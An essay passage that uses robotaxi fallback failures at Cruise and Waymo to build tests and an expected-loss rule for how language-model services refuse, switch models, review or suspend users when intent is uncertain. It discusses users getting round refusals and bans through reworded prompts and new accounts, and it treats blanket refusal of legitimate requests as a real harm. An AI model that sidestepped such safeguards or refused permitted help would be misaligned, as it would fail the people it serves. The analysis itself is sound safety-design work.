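Verification leaves out many honest people, so providers will keep refusing requests, switching models and closing accounts based on guesses about who is asking. An assessor can still test whether those fallbacks are safe, and two failures of driverless taxis in San Francisco suggest what to test for. In 2023 a car moved when it should have stayed still, and in 2025 many cars blocked the streets by not moving.

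### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi braked, hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

Cruise (2024) gave California's utilities regulator an investigation report with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent traced the second movement to the software misidentifying where the car had hit the pedestrian. The software was meant to make an emergency stop after a severe collision, and to move to the outermost lane and stop there after a milder one. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the adjacent lane. The software therefore recorded a side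 impact, treated it as less severe and began to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept where it had stopped.

The drag ended because a monitor designed for other problems detected that one rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others, and the software entered a degraded state that stopped the car. Without this, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). Cruise had five degraded states, ranging from one in which the car finishes its shift to one in which it stops quickly in its lane. This is close to the hierarchy that *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* recommends. But the states were graded responses to the car's own malfunctions, and Exponent found no hardware or software fault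 that contributed to the accident.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote help after a collision, even if it blocks the road, and suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have led the designers to make the car pull over instead. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 units. The company estimated that the flaw could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. It changed the software so that the car would stay still in the same circumstances.

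The software's guess about the impact was like a language model's guess about a user's intent. Pulling over was appropriate after a minor side impact but terrible with a person under the car. Staying still would have blocked a lane but been tolerable in either case, so the software could have been safe without classifying the impact correctly.

### The Waymo cars that waited

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it may proceed, and waits for a reply.

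Waymo (2026) described the next few hours to the state regulator. The cars had no notable trouble at first. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of those stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

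A city hearing in March 2026 discussed the consequences. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted each stop as a separate car.

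Each of these waits was defensible on its own. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. In this outage, hundreds of cars met the same problem on the same evening. Even a small overload can cause long delays. If cars send 12 requests a minute and the staff can answer 10, then after 55 minutes 110 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 11 minutes.

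The queue may also have been badly organised. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images from that day. Staff who handle each car separately may respond to a car that cannot move until another has gone. Smith also argues again that the minimal risk condition should have a minimum standard, and that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

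Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars ask for help less often. These changes address power cuts, but in November 2026 the company paused its San Francisco service again after cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Robotaxi operators around the world rely on remote staff to varying degrees (Insurance Journal, 2025, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*), so other companies could face similar overloads.

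### Seven tests

A fallback needs a defined end state. Waymo's cars waited for a reply, and the company describes no limit on the wait in its accounts. UN Regulation No. 157 requires a car to start its stopping manoeuvre if the driver has not responded, normally after at least ten seconds. The designer of a language-model service should be able to write down what the user still has, what the service withholds, and until when. "Under review" meets this test only if the designer also sets a deadline and states what happens when it passes.

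The system must also be able to reach the end state when parts of it fail. Cruise's car needed an accurate picture of its surroundings to pull over safely, but it had lost track of the pedestrian. Brettin and colleagues hold that a manoeuvre which stops a vehicle without analysing the environment does not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre. An assessor can test a service by overloading the weaker model, removing the reviewers or feeding the software a wrong classification. The service should then withhold at least as much dangerous help as planned and keep showing emergency contacts, because a failure that blocks everything can harm someone in danger.

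When intent is inferred, the most relevant test is that the result must be *acceptable whether the user is malicious or not*. The assessor takes a flagged request and estimates the harm the fallback would allow, first assuming that an intruder sent it and then that an administrator did. The fallback fails if either result is unacceptable, however unlikely that user is. Cruise's pull-over would have failed this test, because it was acceptable only if the software had classified the collision correctly.

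A fallback must also hold up under repeated attempts to undo it. Cruise's car stopped, but its own software abandoned the stop almost at once. In a chat service, the pressure to abandon a fallback comes from the user. If a fallback holds in 95% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it holds through 20 attempts only 36% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests never get through and an adversary learns from each failure. But when Uppaal and colleagues reworded a prompt, they found a mixture of safe and unsafe answers in about a quarter of cases, so a single trial is weak evidence. The assessor should let testers open new accounts and count how many eventually get the dangerous help.

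A fallback that works for one user may not be tolerable when it is triggered for many users at once. A faulty classifier update could flag most members of a profession in one afternoon, and a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers in June 2026. An assessor can replay a normal day's traffic with ten times the usual number of alarms and measure the delays at the weaker model, the review desk and the appeals desk. The assessor should vary the cause of the surge between trials, because a service prepared for one kind of surge may not cope with another.

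Outsiders can correct a bad fallback only if they can see it and appeal it. By the morning of 3 October 2023, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The investigators in Cruise's filing found that staff played or tried to play the full video to state and federal regulators that day, but did not point out the dragging. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. Waymo was also slow to give details. Its representative told the regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo first treated its stoppage figures as confidential, then released them three weeks later. At the March hearing, it still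 would not disclose how many cars each remote operator covers.

When a language-model service falls back, the person affected should learn that it did, why, and how to contest it. One way to check this is to block some testers and ask them afterwards to explain what happened.

Finally, a fallback must include a way to return to normal service. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safe failures from unsafe ones, and they expect a safe failure to come with a recovery process. A failed train, for example, halts, and its operator takes it out of service. In San Francisco, some of the recovery work fell to emergency crews, who moved at least two of the cars themselves. City officials and Waymo agreed that this reliance on emergency crews was excessive. An assessor should therefore measure how long a harmless tester takes to regain normal service and who does the work, since a provider can shift that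 work onto honest users by making them prove they meant no harm.

### The five fallbacks compared

The ratings below are judgements based on how the current services work. A different design could change several of them.

| Test | Refusal | Partial answer | Model switch | Human review | Account restriction or suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined end state | Clear in chat, less so for an agent in mid-task | Vague, since the safe level of detail varies | Clear: a named model answers | Only with a deadline and an interim rule | Clear for a ban, unclear for an unannounced limit |
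| Reachable when parts fail | Usually | Depends on the model recognising the danger | Yes, if an overload leads to refusal | Only if the service withholds the action meanwhile | Yes for the account, not for the person |
| Acceptable under either intent | Often, but not in an emergency | Often, unless the useful part is the dangerous part | Yes, if the weaker model is safe in that subject | Yes, if the user can wait | Rarely |
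| Stable under repeated attempts | Weak | Weak, because pieces add up | Strong once a request is flagged | Moderate | Weak if new accounts are easy to open |
| Bearable en masse | Yes for the provider, costly for users | Yes | Needs spare capacity | No | No: whole teams lose access and appeals pile up |
| Visible and open to appeal | Visible, but rarely open to appeal | Omissions may be hard to notice | Visible if labelled | Often opaque | Reasons are often missing |
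| A way back | Next message | Next message | Next turn or a menu | After the decision | Slow |

No fallback passes every test. Switching to a weaker model does best when the danger comes from a rare ability that the weaker model lacks, but it is useless when the danger comes from a fact that every model has learned. Suspension does worst, so the provider should have strong evidence before using it. Human review is hard to replace when a case depends on a contract or an employer's confirmation, but it needs an interim fallback until the review is finished.

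An assessor should not score a fallback by how many tests it passes, because a clear notice and a quick appeal do not make up for leaving a person in danger during the next ten minutes.

### Choosing by expected loss

Sometimes every available fallback does serious harm to somebody. The designer then has to weigh the harms by how likely they are. If p is the probability that the user is malicious, given all the evidence, the expected loss of an action is

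p × loss if malicious + (1 − p) × loss if benign

and the rule is to choose the action with the lowest total. The condition given earlier for restricting an account is the same rule applied to two options.

A nurse, a frightened parent, a person thinking of suicide or a poisoner might ask a general assistant how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The first calculation treats the nurse and the parent as benign and the poisoner as malicious. It leaves out the person thinking of suicide, whose case needs to be considered separately.

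A full answer states the amounts. A partial answer leaves them out, explains that an overdose can be an emergency even before symptoms appear, and tells the user to call a poison centre or the emergency services at once if anyone may have taken too much. A refusal only declines the request, and a suspension closes the account. The losses are invented.

| Action | Loss if malicious | Loss if benign | Best when p is |
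|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1,000 | 0 | below 0.1% |
| Partial answer | 50 | 1 | 0.1% to 23% |
| Refusal | 20 | 10 | 23% to 86% |
| Suspension | 5 | 100 | above 86% |

The last column follows from the other two. The full and partial answers are equally good when 1,000p = 50p + (1 − p), which gives p = 1/951, or about 0.1%. In general, the point at which a stricter action becomes better is

extra benign loss / (extra benign loss + malicious loss avoided)

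Refusing instead of giving a partial answer increases the loss by 9 if intent is benign and reduces it by 30 if intent is malicious, so refusal has the lower expected loss once the probability of malicious intent exceeds 9/39, or 23%. Suspending the user instead of refusing increases the benign loss by 90 and reduces the malicious loss by 15, which puts the threshold for suspension at 90/105, or 86%.

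In the invented service described earlier, 1.7% of alarms were correct after two automated checks. At that probability, the expected losses are 17 for the full answer, 1.8 for the partial answer, 10.2 for the refusal and 98.4 for the suspension. The partial answer would still have the lowest expected loss if the estimate of p were several times too high or too low, because it is the best option over a roughly 200-fold range of p. A provider with a good partial answer therefore needs only a rough estimate of intent.

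The table leaves out two of the fallbacks because they fit this question badly. A weaker model can give the same facts about a common painkiller, so switching to one would change little. A human reviewer might reply after the parent has had to act.

### Changing the losses

The switch points depend heavily on the invented numbers. If a suspended poisoner moves to a service where nobody is watching, the loss from suspending a malicious user might rise from 5 to 25. Refusal would then have a lower loss than suspension in both columns, so suspension would never be best, even if the provider were certain of the user's intent. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge returned to ChatGPT through a second account, which shows that a ban can have less effect than it appears to.

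For a request that could help someone start an epidemic, the loss from giving a malicious user a full answer might be a million. The partial answer is then better whenever the probability that the user is malicious exceeds about one in a million. Nothing a stranger says in a conversation could show that the probability is lower than that, so the decision depends almost entirely on the content of the request rather than on evidence about the user's intent.

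The partial answer may also become more dangerous. If its loss under malicious intent rises from 50 to 1,000, refusal becomes the better choice once the probability of malicious intent reaches slightly under 1%, instead of 23%. This is realistic because high-level answers in the *OpenSafeIntent* tests were often unsafe.

Other changes favour giving more help. If the leaflet in the packet already contains nearly everything in the full answer, the answer adds little to what the poisoner can do. If that lowers the malicious loss from 1,000 to 60, the full answer stays best until p reaches 9%. If a child may already have swallowed the tablets, the parent's loss from a refusal might be 200 instead of 10, and the partial answer would then be better than refusing until p reached about 87%.

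A provider will not know any of these losses exactly. The calculation is still useful because the provider has to state how much harm it attributes to each mistake. An assessor can then check whether the choice stays the same when the numbers change. The policy is weak if raising the malicious loss from 50 to 60 would change the choice.

### The person at risk

A person thinking of suicide fits neither class. This user does not want to harm anyone else, but a full answer could be as dangerous as giving it to the poisoner, and a refusal or a ban could leave the person alone in a crisis. Such users are also hard to recognise. In an account of how it tests Claude on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic acknowledges that users' intentions in these conversations are often ambiguous.

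Suppose the losses for a person at risk are 1,000 for a full answer, 20 for a partial answer that also offers crisis support, 200 for a bare refusal and 500 for a suspension. Suppose also that, based on the conversation, there is a 90% chance that the user is at risk, a 10% chance that the user is a nurse or a parent, and a negligible chance that the user is a poisoner. The expected losses then depend on how the provider classifies the person at risk.

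| Action | Counted as malicious | Counted as benign | Counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Partial answer | 45.1 | 1 | 18.1 |
| Refusal | 19 | 10 | 181 |
| Suspension | 14.5 | 100 | 460 |

A provider that can only class this person as malicious or benign must either suspend the account or give the full answer. Both would be serious mistakes, and better detection would not prevent them, because the provider in this example has read the situation correctly but has no category that fits. With a third class, the partial answer is clearly best.

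The remedy is to add up the losses over as many kinds of user as the case needs. A designer can find missing kinds by asking whom each fallback would badly hurt. Teenagers and people whom someone is threatening may each need to be counted separately.

### Three positions on uncertain intent

One position is that a provider should use only fallbacks that are safe whether the user's intent is benign or harmful. Yuan and colleagues lean toward this position with safe-completion training. This approach gives the provider less reason to search a user's history. It works well for the painkiller question because the same partial answer helps the parent and is of little use to the poisoner.

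It works badly for the administrator's exploit, where the useful code is also the dangerous code. Refusing both the administrator and the intruder counts as safe only if the provider ignores the harm of leaving the flaw unrepaired. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to account for that harm without judging the individual. It rates a request by its contribution to an attack, its offensive risk, its technical complexity, its defensive benefit, and how often legitimate users are likely to make such a request. The last rating involves a probability for a type of request rather than for a person. The framework also gives three example policies for turning the ratings into decisions to comply or refuse, so two providers can rate a request the same way but choose different levels of caution.

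Others would block requests on weak evidence when the harm could be catastrophic. Anthropic did this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. The expected-loss rule supports this position when the possible loss is large enough. Bloomfield and Rushby's argument about learning from failures also supports it. They consider that strategy reasonable where some failures are acceptable, but not where the harm would be irreversible, because nobody could recover and adjust.

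But a large enough imagined loss can justify blocking almost anything. An estimate that one answer could cause a million deaths may be even less reliable than the estimate of p. Blocking can also be catastrophic if it delays a vaccine. A provider that takes this position should have to describe how the answer would lead to the disaster and show that the answer adds something the user could not easily get elsewhere. The provider should also keep narrowing the block, as Anthropic did for biology two months after the launch.

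Uppaal and colleagues, who call safe completion a "calibration problem", represent a third view, in which the response depends on the evidence of intent. This makes the best use of what the provider knows, and only this approach can give the administrator the exploit while withholding it from the intruder.

The weakness of graded responses is that the evidence of intent can be unreliable, since a poisoner can also claim to be a nurse. Evidence from outside the conversation is more reliable, but it favours people whose institution can vouch for them. Graded responses are therefore easiest to defend when the added help is valuable, the possible harm is limited, and the evidence is hard to fake. A frightened parent should not need credentials to get the number of a poison centre.

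### When the harm happens elsewhere

A critic could object that the term "minimal risk condition", borrowed from automated driving, has no meaning here because no state of a chat service fits it. Stopping a car removes most of the danger, but the harm from a chat service happens in somebody's kitchen or on a company's network, perhaps weeks later, through a person whom the provider cannot stop.

As the objection says, a refusal doesn't stop the poisoner, who may read the leaflet instead. But cars differ from chat services less than the objection assumes. The worst effects of Waymo's stopped cars also occurred outside the cars, in a delayed ambulance and at two fires. Bloomfield and Rushby trace many system failures to designers who drew the system's boundary too narrowly, around the mechanism and its direct users. A stop or a ban can fail for this reason if designers judge its safety only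 by what happens inside the car or the service.

The objection is also weaker for agents, because much of the danger comes from what the system is doing. The designer can specify a state in which the agent has stopped, the records are consistent and nobody has lost access.

For a chat service, the provider can control only what its own system adds. A workable condition for a safe fallback is that the service gives the user no significant dangerous help beyond what they can already easily get, and still provides any warning or emergency contact they may need. Switching to a weaker model relies on the same comparison, since anyone can already use that model. Meeting this condition does not undo help the service has already given or settle whether to call the police about a user who is planning an attack.

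An assessor can measure how much a fallback helps by giving it to one group of testers, giving another group only ordinary sources, and comparing how far each group gets. Ordinary sources for the painkiller question include the leaflet in the packet, which changes slowly. Those for the administrator's exploit include every other model on the market, so the test result may be out of date within months.
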